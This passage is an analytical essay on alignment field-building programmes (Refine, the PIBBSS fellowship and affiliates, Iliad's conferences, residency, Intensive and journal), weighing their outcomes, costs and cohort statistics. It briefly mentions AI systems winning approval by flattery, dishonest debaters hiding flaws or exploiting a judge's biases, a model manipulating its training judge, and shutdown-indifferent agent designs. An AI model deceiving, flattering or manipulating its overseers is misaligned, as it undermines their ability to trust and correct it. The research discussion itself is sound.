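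He was happy with much of the rest. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and he found some of them exciting. They became more productive and got to know many other researchers. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. The comparison with the alternative is helpful, but the participants may have been generous to an organiser they had just spent three months with.

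Five established researchers had agreed to review the work of at least some participants and say whether it excited them. Two of them, Kosoy and Ramana Kumar, had written papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. Shimi reports that several alignment researchers thought the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. He adds that some feedback was negative, and that some participants may have brought part of this understanding with them because they had worked in alignment before Refine. He does not say what each of the five researchers thought of the work.

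*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an assessment of Conjecture, devotes only two sentences to Refine and concludes from Shimi's account that the programme seems not to have achieved its goals. But when a reader asked whether MATS or similar programmes had published statistics that could be compared with Refine's score, Shimi knew of none.

### Why Shimi thought it failed

Shimi thought this happened because he had not aimed carefully enough at radically different agendas. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the applicants were alike in many ways. Linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. PIBBSS recruited more widely, but it also had trouble with the social sciences.

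He also thought he should have selected more strictly. To do independent research straight after a three-month program, people need to want to start at once, cope with the emotional and material difficulties, generate their own ideas and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well overall, but each needed to improve at least one of these traits. Stricter selection would probably raise the score, but perhaps only by admitting people who were about to start their own agendas anyway.

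His last explanation was the teaching, which had consisted mostly of discussing two of his favourite themes and giving feedback on ideas. He now thought participants should begin with a broad tour of existing research, try to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment, and do exercises such as working out how a piece of research would eventually make AI safer. He thought the participants did come to understand the problem, but too slowly. He had to spend much of his time as a mentor translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

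This remedy partly conflicts with the original argument, because Shimi had kept teaching to a minimum so that participants would not absorb the field's assumptions, and he now wanted to teach them more about the field at the start. Introducing people to many approaches may well do less harm than training them in one. But Refine's participants had one mentor with strong views about how to study alignment, and they may have picked up his assumptions instead of somebody else's. With only one cohort, nobody can tell which of the three explanations matters most.

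Shimi also came to doubt the goal itself. In his view, the hard part of alignment is working out what has to be done and who could do it, and training new researchers in the hope that they will find out passes that question on to them. He thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of his own. But he had a plan for studying why alignment is hard, which was his team's job at Conjecture, and he believed that most field-builders he knew were better at field-building than he was. Other programmes had also grown since he conceived Refine. For these reasons, he planned no second cohort.

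This is a good reason for Shimi to stop, but a weaker one for donors, most of whom have no plan of their own for solving alignment and have to pay somebody else to look for one.

### How much five people can show

Two people who later discussed Refine online thought Shimi's standard was too harsh. One expected very few participants to find a genuinely new direction, even in a programme that did everything right, and thought the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, two of the five had succeeded. The other preferred to ask whether established researchers thought the participants were well on the way to promising new directions, which those researchers could judge much sooner.

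Both considered three months too short. Kidd's estimate that a "Connector" takes 12 to 24 months to develop supports this, though he was describing a somewhat different kind of researcher. But a longer programme has to be better than whatever the participants would otherwise have done with a year or two of their time.

The small cohort is also a reason for caution about the score. If each of the five participants independently had a 10% chance of producing a radically different agenda, the chance that all five would fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A programme that averaged one new agenda for every two cohorts would therefore have cohorts that produced none more often than not.

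| True success rate per participant | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 90% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 45% | 5% |

At the 95% level, five failures rule out only success rates above about 45% with a one-sided limit, or 52% with a two-sided interval. Anyone who expected Refine to work for half its participants was very probably wrong. But a donor is more likely to be trying to tell a rate of, say, 2% from one of 10%, and five failures are only about one and a half times as likely at 2% as at 10%.

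If the $234,121 grant was for Refine and covered its full cost, a success rate of 10% would mean about $470,000 per new agenda, and a rate of 2% about $2.3 million. At a true rate of 10%, Shimi would have needed 29 participants for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would have taken six cohorts of five.

The calculation overstates the evidence because the five attempts were not independent. The participants shared a mentor and a curriculum, and had heard about Refine through similar channels, so one bad decision could have ruined all five attempts. As evidence about incubators in general, Refine is closer to one trial than to five.

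### After Refine

The score also came very early. The later work of three participants gives some idea of what it might have missed, but isn't enough for a new score out of five because it leaves out Gietelink Oldenziel and Linsefors.

Chin had spent more than ten years as a reservoir engineer in oil and gas. At Refine he explored what AI safety could learn from engineering safety, and one of his posts from that time is titled *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*, he became a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which turns research into text for technical standards that support laws such as the EU AI Act. He also studies how advanced AI could cause harm and whether existing standards reduce the risk. His work since Refine draws on his unusual background, as Shimi had hoped, but it is in governance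 rather than conceptual alignment.

In November 2022, Bricman received $50,182 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a year of research on debate, an established approach in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Bricman later worked on *Hashmarks*, a method for testing AI systems on sensitive subjects without publishing the correct answers.

Leake came closest to what Shimi wanted. The same fund gave Leake $30,000 in February 2023 for six months of independent research, and within about three months Leake had announced a new organisation, described in *Orthogonal* as a European non-profit for agent foundations with plans to hire researchers and run a fellowship. Its main agenda starts from a goal written in mathematics. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023) describes two steps. The researchers first define a goal that would lead to a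 good world if an AI pursued it, then design an AI that takes such a goal as its input and acts on it. Their best candidate for the goal was QACI. Leake and Persson later wrote it out in full as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

Within months of Refine, one participant was leading an organisation with its own agenda. Whether this would change Shimi's score depends on how one reads "radically", since Leake places the work within agent foundations and largely shares MIRI's view of the risk. It also depends on how much of the agenda Leake would have developed without Refine, which is impossible to tell from a cohort of five with no comparison group.

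## The PIBBSS fellowship: bringing in researchers from other sciences

Shimi thought Refine's applicants were too alike because he had advertised among effective altruists and rationalists. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruited elsewhere. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded it in 2021. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship keeps the old name.

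The founders thought that researchers in several sciences already knew a good deal about intelligent behaviour outside machines. Neuroscientists study brains, ecologists study groups of animals, and lawyers study how rules change what companies do. Their different questions and methods may help them notice parts of the AI problem that computer scientists and mathematicians miss. In its first call for applicants, PIBBSS listed evolutionary biology, linguistics, sociology, political economy and legal theory, among other fields.

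Matthew Lutz, a fellow in 2023, had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants. *Retrospective*, by Ammann and her co-organiser Dušan Nešić, says he asked what abilities might emerge in a group of language models but not in a single, more powerful one. Someone who tests models one at a time could miss such abilities.

Analogies like this can also fail. Another fellow from that year concluded that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over directly to AI, and that some may not translate into anything useful. Finding this out takes a specialist, whose time the fellowship pays for.

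### The first round

In 2022, PIBBSS accepted 20 of 121 applicants. About five were philosophers, four came from physics or complex systems research, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. Six had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and ten more knew of it but not of the technical discussions. The fellows joined a six-week reading group and then spent twelve weeks on a project, with 14 mentors between them and a stipend of $3,000 a month.

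In its reflections that December, PIBBSS estimated that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising lines of research. But it conceded that too little of this progress had been turned into results that could be shared by the end of the summer. It partly blamed academic incentives, which led some fellows to aim for papers, which take much longer than forum posts.

A reader asked why the organisers had not linked to the work they praised. The organisers replied that some fellows had submitted manuscripts, while others were still working or wanted to check that publication would do no harm. A few projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research. These are respectable reasons, but outsiders had little besides the organisers' account to judge the work by.

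The organisers also compared the projects by type. Just over half were about the foundations of agency, complex systems or minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Projects that applied ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to machine learning had more trouble. A decision theorist already shares most of an agent-foundations researcher's vocabulary, but an evolutionary biologist first has to work out what in a neural network corresponds to a gene or a habitat. Most of the fellows who managed this already knew some machine learning.

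Outsiders did best when their discipline was already close to AI safety research, which is a problem for the original idea because these outsiders were also the least likely to bring an unfamiliar framing.

### More structure and more experience

In 2023 PIBBSS took 18 fellows and 11 mentors and asked fellows for more writing than before. Fellows submitted reports at the start, middle and end of the program, covering their goal and plan, how the work could reduce risks from AI, how the project might fail, and what they had done so far. Grant applicants answer similar questions, but these fellows already had their places. They worked remotely for the first half of the summer, spent six weeks together in a Prague office, and presented their projects at a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

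Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the research than they had been in 2022, and gave the reports part of the credit. But the fellows also had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows, and most were postdocs or near the end of a PhD. One fellow said the Prague office had made it possible to write most of a paper of over 70 pages in six weeks.

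In 2024 the fellows spent the full three months in London, in a shared office for AI safety researchers. PIBBSS describes twelve projects from that year and reports that the fellows were again more senior than the previous cohort and their results closer to publication. The organisers had to drop the closing retreat to save money, and later thought it had mattered more than they had realised.

Funding for the fellowship then grew. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants from Open Philanthropy in April 2025 totaling $1,686,290, about seven times the $239,000 that Open Philanthropy had given the fellowship earlier. The 2025 round added a track for up to six fellows working on cooperation between AI systems, which PIBBSS ran with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

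In 2026 the fellowship began running twice a year. The summer round was in London and came with $4,000 a month plus help with housing. For the first winter round, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, PIBBSS offered about 20 researchers $3,000 a month, accommodation, a return flight and meals on working days. Applicants don't need a project in mind. They develop one during the interviews, when PIBBSS also matches them with a mentor.

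A PIBBSS fellow has to find a topic that an established alignment researcher wants to supervise, so mentors have a lot of influence over which framings enter the field. Shimi had complained that newcomers absorb the assumptions of whoever trains them, though an experienced biologist may resist this better than a student would. In 2023, PIBBSS also let a handful of fellows work without a mentor if it liked their direction and had evidence that they could work alone. It thought this had gone well.

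### Three projects

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, proposed using tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to make AI companies bear the risks they create. He combined strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove the company was careless, with punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

The punitive damages deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for or insure. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion instead. No company could pay $10 trillion, so the threat of having to pay it would do little to deter one. But the expected loss from that risk is $1 billion, and a court could add about that much to the $10 million. The company would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe. The scheme depends on smaller accidents coming first and on courts being able to estimate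 what might have happened.

Weil published the paper, and PIBBSS reports on its fundraising page that AI safety researchers reviewed it favourably and the news site Vox covered it. Weil has since become a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and on PrincInt's home page he credits the PIBBSS fellowship with his start in AI safety. He had joined PrincInt's board by 2024, so he isn't a neutral source. His project is still a clear case of an outsider bringing a framing from another discipline.

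Magdalena Wache, a fellow in 2024, worked on factored space models, a way of describing cause and effect across levels of detail. Most causal models use arrows between variables and work poorly when one variable completely determines another, as the motion of a gas's molecules determines its temperature. A factored space model starts from a set of independent factors and defines every variable as a function of them. Two variables are structurally independent if they have no factor in common.

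Structural independence is different from ordinary statistical independence. Suppose you toss two fair coins and take the variables "the first coin lands heads" and "the two coins match". Knowing the first doesn't help you predict the second, so they are statistically independent. But they are not structurally independent, because both depend on the first coin. Their statistical independence depends on the coins being fair. If the second coin landed heads 90% of the time, the coins would match with a probability of 90% when the first lands heads and only 10% when it lands tails.

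An AI system's goals, if it has any, are presumably a coarse description of activity in many artificial neurons, so a theory of this kind could be useful. Wache wrote a comprehensive formal account, published as a full paper. PIBBSS praised its polish and its "strong distillation work", meaning clear explanation of difficult ideas. The framework grew out of earlier work by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, so Wache was developing a framing that alignment researchers already had. PIBBSS published its assessment in December 2024, too soon to tell whether other researchers would build on the paper.

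Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, joined the same cohort to work on singular learning theory. This branch of Bayesian statistics studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity is the free energy F, which measures how badly a model explains the data when averaged over all its settings. For n data points,

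F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant,

where L is the error per data point at the best settings. The numbers λ and m describe the shape of the set of best settings. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1.

Suppose a model predicts y as a × b × x plus noise, but y is actually unrelated to x. The model is right whenever a or b is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With a million data points, an ordinary two-parameter model has a penalty of log n, about 13.8. This model's penalty is 6.9 − 2.6, or about 4.3, so it counts as much simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

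With penalties this small, the constant can matter. Liokumovich derived constant and higher-order terms. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for weighting parameter settings before seeing any data. The usual version fails here because it gives no weight to settings that can change slightly without affecting the predictions.

The work belongs to developmental interpretability, which uses the theory to study how structure forms in a network during training. PIBBSS credits Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Refine's five participants, with starting that agenda by scouting the mathematician Daniel Murfet. Liokumovich presented his results in a talk. He planned to keep collaborating with researchers in the area and perhaps supervise doctoral students in AI safety. PIBBSS thinks he might not have moved into this work otherwise.

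Of the three, only Weil brought a new way of stating the problem. Wache and Liokumovich strengthened framings the field already had. That work is valuable, but it could also have won a proposal grant.

For one project on the 2023 list, Nora and Dusan give the aims but note that no written work was submitted. Erin Cooper intended to distinguish deceptive or manipulative communication by an AI system from communication in good faith, and then to ask when a user would be justified in trusting such a system. The project may have changed how Cooper or others thought, but nobody can check. One such case among 18 is a small number for a programme that invites people to try unfamiliar subjects.

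### Ratings by mentors

In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. But they were rating work they had helped with, by fellows they had helped choose. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, explained in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS* that mentors make the final decisions on fellows. PIBBSS doesn't say how many mentors didn't answer, or how they would have rated a typical project elsewhere.

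Most of the mentors also found mentoring more useful than their typical work. In 2022, eight of ten had called it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those eight had called it better. These answers compare the programme with an alternative only for the mentors. They don't cover what the fellows would have done that summer or what else a donor could have funded.

One mentor in 2024 called a result "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). A mentor can rank a paper this way because there are many others to compare it with. Ranking a project like Cooper's is much harder.

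The fellows' careers are easier to follow. Jan Kirchner went from neuroscience to Anthropic, Agustín Martinez Suñé became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, and another alumnus founded AFFINE. PrincInt advertises 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". But PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows by the end of 2024 and has taken around 20 a year since, so the 73 may be nearly everyone who had finished. Many of them were already at universities before the fellowship.

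### Legible output and the range of subjects

By 2024 the organisers had more finished research to show, but they saw more projects on present-day machine learning and wanted to restore the balance. Kidd had the same worry when he made his grant. An obvious explanation is that work that produces results within three months does better in reports and with experienced academics, and experimenting on a language model produces results in that time more reliably than developing a new theory of institutions.

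The timing fits this only partly.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects described | about 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Mainly about machine-learning systems or their training | about 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Required progress reports | No | Three | Yes |
| Research experience | Lowest | About 3 years more | Higher again |

The 2022 figures are the organisers' own estimates, and the later ones are rough counts from the project descriptions. By these figures, the share was a little over a third in 2022 and a third in 2023, when the reports began and experience rose most. It passed half only in 2024. By then Ammann and Teixeira wanted theorists to get feedback from real systems sooner. Their preferences probably explain more of the shift than the reports do, but three small cohorts are too few to separate the two.

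In her reply to Kidd, Ammann favoured giving 10–15% of the cohort to empirical machine learning, and said that above 20% she would start to worry about losing something essential. At least three of the twelve projects in 2024 (25%) consisted of experiments on language models. Teixeira did not want his own taste to limit the fellowship. He thought MIRI's turn to policy had strengthened the case for hosting theory that he would not choose himself.

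The shortage of social scientists, by contrast, predates the reports. In 2022 PIBBSS already thought it had done badly at attracting people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and sociology. A year later Nora and Dusan still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems, but found that neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and people who study dynamical systems responded better. So the programme never had many social scientists, though Weil, whose paper is among the fellowship's best-known results, came from law.

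Aron Vallinder, a fellow in 2024, brought an old question from the social sciences to current machine learning by studying how norms of cooperation evolve among language models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, the project used economic games such as the public goods game, in which everyone gains if all players pay into a common pot, but each player does better by keeping the money. Vallinder finished the experiment and wrote it up, and a conference accepted a short version.

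The Foundation paid specifically for research on cooperation, so a donor can widen the range of subjects by reserving money for a neglected one, provided the donor already knows which subject is neglected. The call for the Cape Town round again lists political and economic theory, media studies and the humanities. The first call was just as broad, so we can't tell much from the wording about who will come.

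### The affiliate programme

Three months is little time to learn a new field and reframe its problems, so in October 2023 PIBBSS announced a longer programme for researchers who could already work independently. Affiliates received $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to twelve, and had regular calls with someone from PIBBSS. They could pursue their own agendas but had to attend retreats and write a quarterly report on their progress and plans. This comes close to protected time, though PIBBSS assessed how promising the research was before admitting anyone and reviewed it before any extension.

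Its best-known affiliate is Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist who had worked at Stanford. He applied computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must keep track of to make predictions. For example, a hidden process with three possible states might produce a string of symbols. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each state, and the three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and for some processes the possible points form a fractal. Shai and his colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings from such a process and found the same fractal in its internal activity.

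Shai went on to found Simplex, a research organisation that develops this approach. PIBBSS lent him engineering help, which improved his experiments. Ammann regards the case as a model for what PIBBSS could do, but she noted that his ideas were already relatively mature when he brought them to PIBBSS. As with the two papers from MIRI's workshops, the support helped a researcher who already had a framing.

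PIBBSS was supporting six affiliates at one point in 2024 but mentioned only three in its call that December. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* now lists pay of $6,000 to $10,000 a month but says, without giving a reason, that it is not actively enrolling anyone.

Lack of money is a plausible reason. At the launch, PIBBSS wanted to offer at least two more six-month affiliateships than it could afford, at $35,000 each. It later put the cost of an affiliate at $50,000 and that of a three-month fellow at $30,000. An affiliate was therefore slightly cheaper per month, but in January 2025 PIBBSS said it would spend unrestricted donations on more fellows first. Open Philanthropy also gave $1.7 million for the fellowship that spring. Gavin Leech, who has volunteered on the admissions team, observed that PIBBSS usually has less than a year's money in hand, although its strategy depends on a few large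 successes over a long period. With so little in reserve, PIBBSS can't easily promise someone twelve months.

For 2026, PrincInt advertised longer posts, two-year postdoctoral positions run jointly with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. They pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year and have an assigned subject, the mathematical foundations of AI interpretability.

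## Iliad: conferences, courses and residencies for mathematicians

Like the Toronto posts, almost everything Iliad runs is for mathematicians. Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. It began with a conference in 2024, has since added a residency, a taught course and a fellowship, and plans to start a journal.

Iliad announced the first conference with the goal of "finding the True Names of AI alignment". Alignment researchers use "True Name" for a mathematical definition that captures a concept so exactly that it stays accurate even when a powerful AI system optimises for it. User approval, for example, is not the True Name of helpfulness, because a system can win approval by flattery. Iliad is therefore looking for framings that it expects to be mathematical.

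### Conferences where participants set the programme

The first conference drew about 120 people to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, between 28 August and 3 September 2024. Iliad (2025) planned for more than 100 people in August 2025. For the third conference, on 3–7 August 2026, it planned for 150 to 200, according to Iliad's *Announcing*. Iliad advertised each conference as five days long and free to attend, and offered help with travel and accommodation to people who needed it. In 2024 it had many more applicants than places.

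All three were "unconferences", where participants propose and lead their own sessions and choose which ones to attend. At an ordinary conference, a committee picks the talks months ahead from written submissions. At an unconference, a mathematician with a half-formed idea can offer a session on it without first convincing a committee, and she loses only an hour if nobody is interested.

The organisers prefer this format because they believe it is the best way to "release the latent creative energies in everyone attending", but they have published no comparison with a conventional programme. The format suits people who already know what they want to discuss, but a newcomer may not know what to propose or whom to listen to. In 2024 the organisers acknowledged that "freedom can be scary" and ran organised tracks alongside the open sessions. Four covered existing lines of research: singular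 learning theory, computational mechanics, agent foundations and the use of causal models to study agents' incentives. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, led a fifth on how everything fits together.

MIRI had brought about a dozen people together for a week to work on problems it had chosen. Iliad brought together ten times as many with no agreed problem, which makes it more likely that two people with compatible ideas will meet, but gives them only a few days to work together.

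### A residency that ended in a proposal

In January 2026 Iliad and PIBBSS piloted a longer program, a six-week residency at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. It was for people with a PhD or similar research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Each resident worked with an established mentor and was paid $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority.

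PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* lists 35 possible directions. Twenty are marked as more developed, and residents who chose one of these might join an existing team. Residents were to develop the other 15 themselves. Most of the 15 concern agents, including one on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Another of the 15 is extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The residency's plan therefore had room for open-ended theory.

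Every resident was supposed to finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders such as Open Philanthropy and UK AISI to seek another 6 to 24 months of funding. Residents would therefore still have to persuade funders. The residency resembled the planning grants that Open Philanthropy had considered for new agendas, though it was shorter and added a mentor.

This helps a mathematician from outside the field, who may have a good question but no idea who would fund it. Six paid weeks also let her find out whether the question holds up against the existing literature before she promises anyone a result. The drawback is that the deadline favours questions that fit a timetable, and the 20 developed directions include plenty of these.

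Iliad described the funding available to academics moving into alignment as "vast". This was partly optimistic, because the first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project had closed four months before the residency began. Other funding was growing, however.

The residency had a definite target, so its success should be easy to check. But there is no public count of how many residents won funding, and the organisers have not published how many people took part or what they work on now. A list of names and grants would supply most of this information, although some of these researchers would probably have found money without the residency.

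### The Intensive and the Fellowship

Iliad then replaced the residency with two programmes. The Iliad Intensive is a taught course, usually four weeks long, and the Iliad Fellowship gives researchers about three months with a mentor. A student who does well in the Intensive can go on to the Fellowship.

Students on the Intensive work from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, which Iliad estimates is about six and a half hours of learning a day. The April 2026 course had 20 modules, one for each day, with lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises. Iliad says the course is like ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment research, but has more mathematics and less code. Students receive $5,000 for travel and housing, as well as lunch and dinner on working days.

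Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants in April, so their allowances alone came to $80,000. It selected mainly for mathematical expertise, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and also considered research experience and motivation. By the summer, Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) gave a single criterion for all its programmes, "estimated mathematical strength".

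The entry standard was at first less forbidding than this sounds. One prospective applicant had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad replied that this would probably have been enough for the April course, but that it couldn't say how the standard would change.

The Fellowship is more demanding than the residency was. It is aimed at people with a PhD or equivalent experience and provides $6,000 a month for travel and housing. It lasts about twice as long as the residency did, which gives fellows more time to find a question. However, *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) still describes the intended end product as "a fleshed-out research proposal", so fellows have to make a case for their question by the end.

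Both programmes grew fast. Iliad scheduled six Intensives between April and November 2026, which at 16 to 30 students each would mean roughly 100 to 180 people. It also announced three Fellowships beyond the summer and autumn ones, starting in October, November and December. Iliad (2026) said it was expanding because "timelines are short", meaning that very capable AI may arrive soon, and because it had enough good applicants. It was expanding before anyone could know whether the first students would produce useful research. If Iliad is right about the timelines, waiting to find out would have lost valuable time.

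### Teaching the theory first

After the April course, Iliad published the teaching materials, which about 20 people had helped write. They include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. Iliad (2026) reports, without giving ratings, that participants liked the course overall and recommended it, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. A commenter on Iliad's post reports adding the materials to the reading list of the Dovetail fellowship, where people "really liked" them.

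A newcomer can learn in a day what might otherwise take months. The module on debate is a good example. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, far too many for a person to check. The judge asks both for the state of the computation halfway through. If they agree on it, the disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed stretch, and after about 20 rounds only one step is left, which a person can check.

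The same module covers how this can fail. Many real questions don't break down into steps that anyone can check mechanically, and a dishonest debater may give a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find. Another module shows that one rigorous way of explaining a neural network, by proving worst-case guarantees, gives useless guarantees even for simple models. A mathematician who knows this can avoid spending a year on the same idea, or start from the reason it failed.

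Shimi wanted something similar after running Refine. The Intensive also covers the alignment problem before the mathematics, which fits MIRI's experience that mathematicians did better when they thought of their work as AI safety.

Shimi's original worry still applies, because a course can pass on the field's mistakes along with its results. The materials include an argument about coherence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, it will pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then holds C again and has lost three cents. According to the course, any agent that reliably avoids this kind of loss must behave as if it has consistent preferences that a utility function can represent, meaning that one could score every outcome so that the agent prefers those with higher scores.

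A reader objected to this passage and linked to their earlier post disputing the argument. The difficulty is that an agent may be unable to rank some options. For example, someone might prefer a job in Paris with a bonus to the same job without one, but have no preference between either of these and a job in Rome. No utility function fits these preferences, because Rome would need the same score as both Paris jobs, which have different scores. This person could swap the Paris job with the bonus for Rome, then swap Rome for the Paris job without it, and so lose the bonus. They can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already given up.

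Some researchers hope to use gaps of this kind to design an AI that has no preference about whether people shut it down. Another commenter agreed that the objection was true and important, but pointed out that many real tasks come with a complete ranking, such as making a profit, where more is better than less. The commenter asked for concrete examples of an agent with such gaps doing useful work while people could still shut it down.

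A student who accepts the course's version may never look for the kind of agent it seems to rule out. The course offers some protection, because its module on idealised agents covers what happens without the usual assumptions about preferences, and the course's many contributors hold different views. But they all teach alignment as a problem for mathematicians, and Iliad selects students who are likely to agree. Gabriel Weil's work on liability shows that a useful framing can come from someone who would have had little reason to apply.

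With a new subject every day, students also have little time to pursue doubts about the previous day's. Nobody has compared the later work of people who took such a course with that of similar people who didn't, so the choice depends mostly on how promising the existing theories seem. If they are roughly right, learning them is well worth a month.

### Papers, a journal and new groups

The easiest output to count is the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a collection of papers linked to the conferences. The first issue contained nine workshop papers, or about one for every 13 people at the 2024 conference. Iliad (2025) was satisfied with their quality but not with the process. Publication took more than eight months, and reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise because the organisers had assigned each submission at random to other submitters.

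Iliad wanted to finish the second issue within two months and planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an exceptional one. A reviewer would also write a second abstract for each accepted paper, explaining what it contributes and helping people decide whether to read it. Because few people can judge theory, these abstracts could help funders by giving them an expert's assessment without their having to find an expert. Iliad has not published the number of papers for the second issue.

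Such a count would be a poor measure of the conference's effect anyway. Iliad asked for manuscripts by 25 June 2025, two months before the event, and planned to offer featured talks to people whose papers were provisionally accepted. These speakers had therefore done most of the work before they arrived. A better measure would count papers that began at the conferences, but Iliad publishes no list of these.

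| Programme | People | Support | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, 2024 | About 120 | Free ticket, help if needed | 9 workshop papers |
| Conference, 2025 | Over 100 planned | Free ticket, help if needed | No count |
| Residency, January–February 2026 | Not published | $6,000–15,000 | No count of residents funded |
| Intensive, April 2026 | 16 | $5,000 | Course materials |
| Conference, August 2026 | 150–200 planned | Free ticket, help if needed | No count |
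| Fellowship, September–December 2026 | Not published | $6,000 a month | Too early |

The *Proceedings* led to plans for a permanent journal, *Alignment*. MacKinlay and Riedel argue in *An alignment journal coming soon* that existing venues serve foundational work badly, partly because they lack suitable reviewers. Machine learning conferences tend to reward better benchmark scores, and blog posts get no rigorous assessment. The journal would pay reviewers and use AI for routine editorial work, with the eventual aim of publishing papers about a month after submission. It had funding for its first year and was due to open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest.

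One reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including work that is not yet clear even to its author. The reply was sympathetic but discouraging: the journal could only cover fields for which it had a good editor, and publishing work judged by less objective standards would be risky for a new mathematical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. This is sensible for a journal, but it means that theorists who are still searching for a question will have to seek recognition elsewhere.

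Iliad hopes to incubate research groups like Timaeus and Simplex. Neither began at an Iliad event, since Timaeus predates the first conference and Simplex grew out of Adam Shai's work with PIBBSS. Iliad has not named a group that did begin at one. Two years is a short time for a group to emerge, and most of the longer programmes are less than a year old.

### Will anyone use the theory?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told a London workshop in March 2026 that many theoretical proposals have little connection with how companies train and deploy AI systems. According to FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he thinks theory has the most impact when it deals with topics practitioners care about, makes testable predictions and offers concrete solutions. He also thinks theorists should consider how much computing power a method needs and how hard it is to build.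 The podcaster Robert Wiblin gives the talk's title as "How to theorize so empiricists will listen".

Some of the theory that Iliad promotes passes this test, including Shai's work on fractals in transformers. Debate started from ideas in complexity theory, and researchers now run experiments on it. At the same workshop, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind reported that debate can make it harder for a model in training to manipulate the AI system that judges it. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. The halving argument does not cover this case, because it assumes the judge checks the last step correctly.

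Iliad already accepts part of Shah's case. It advertises mentors who have connected deep mathematics with empirical machine learning, and it grants that the field's turn towards experiments is partly justified, because researchers can use today's models to guide and test theory. But it objects that safety research now focuses heavily on near-term problems and whatever experiments can tackle, which leaves abstract, long-term work without institutional support.

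The course materials defend agent foundations more directly, on the grounds that researchers have to reason about superintelligent agents before such systems exist and before anyone can learn from mistakes. On this view, a theorist who studies only what practitioners can test now may miss the problems that matter most. A similar concern led researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus to found a nonprofit in June 2026. Clark (2026) calls it Sequent in *Import AI 461*, and it is apparently the organisation now called Resolution. Its founders think that alignment "is not on track" and want techniques that would justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI.

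Shah doesn't claim to be solving that whole problem. In an interview reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he says his team usually plans three months to five years ahead and does not try to foresee every problem AI might ever cause. Iliad is expanding because it thinks timelines are short, and if superintelligent AI arrives within five years, it falls inside Shah's horizon too. They would then disagree mainly about whether experiments on present systems can reveal the behavior of much more capable ones, rather than about how far ahead to plan. Short timelines also leave theorists less time to turn an abstract result into something a company can use.

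## AFFINE: a month-long seminar with no required output

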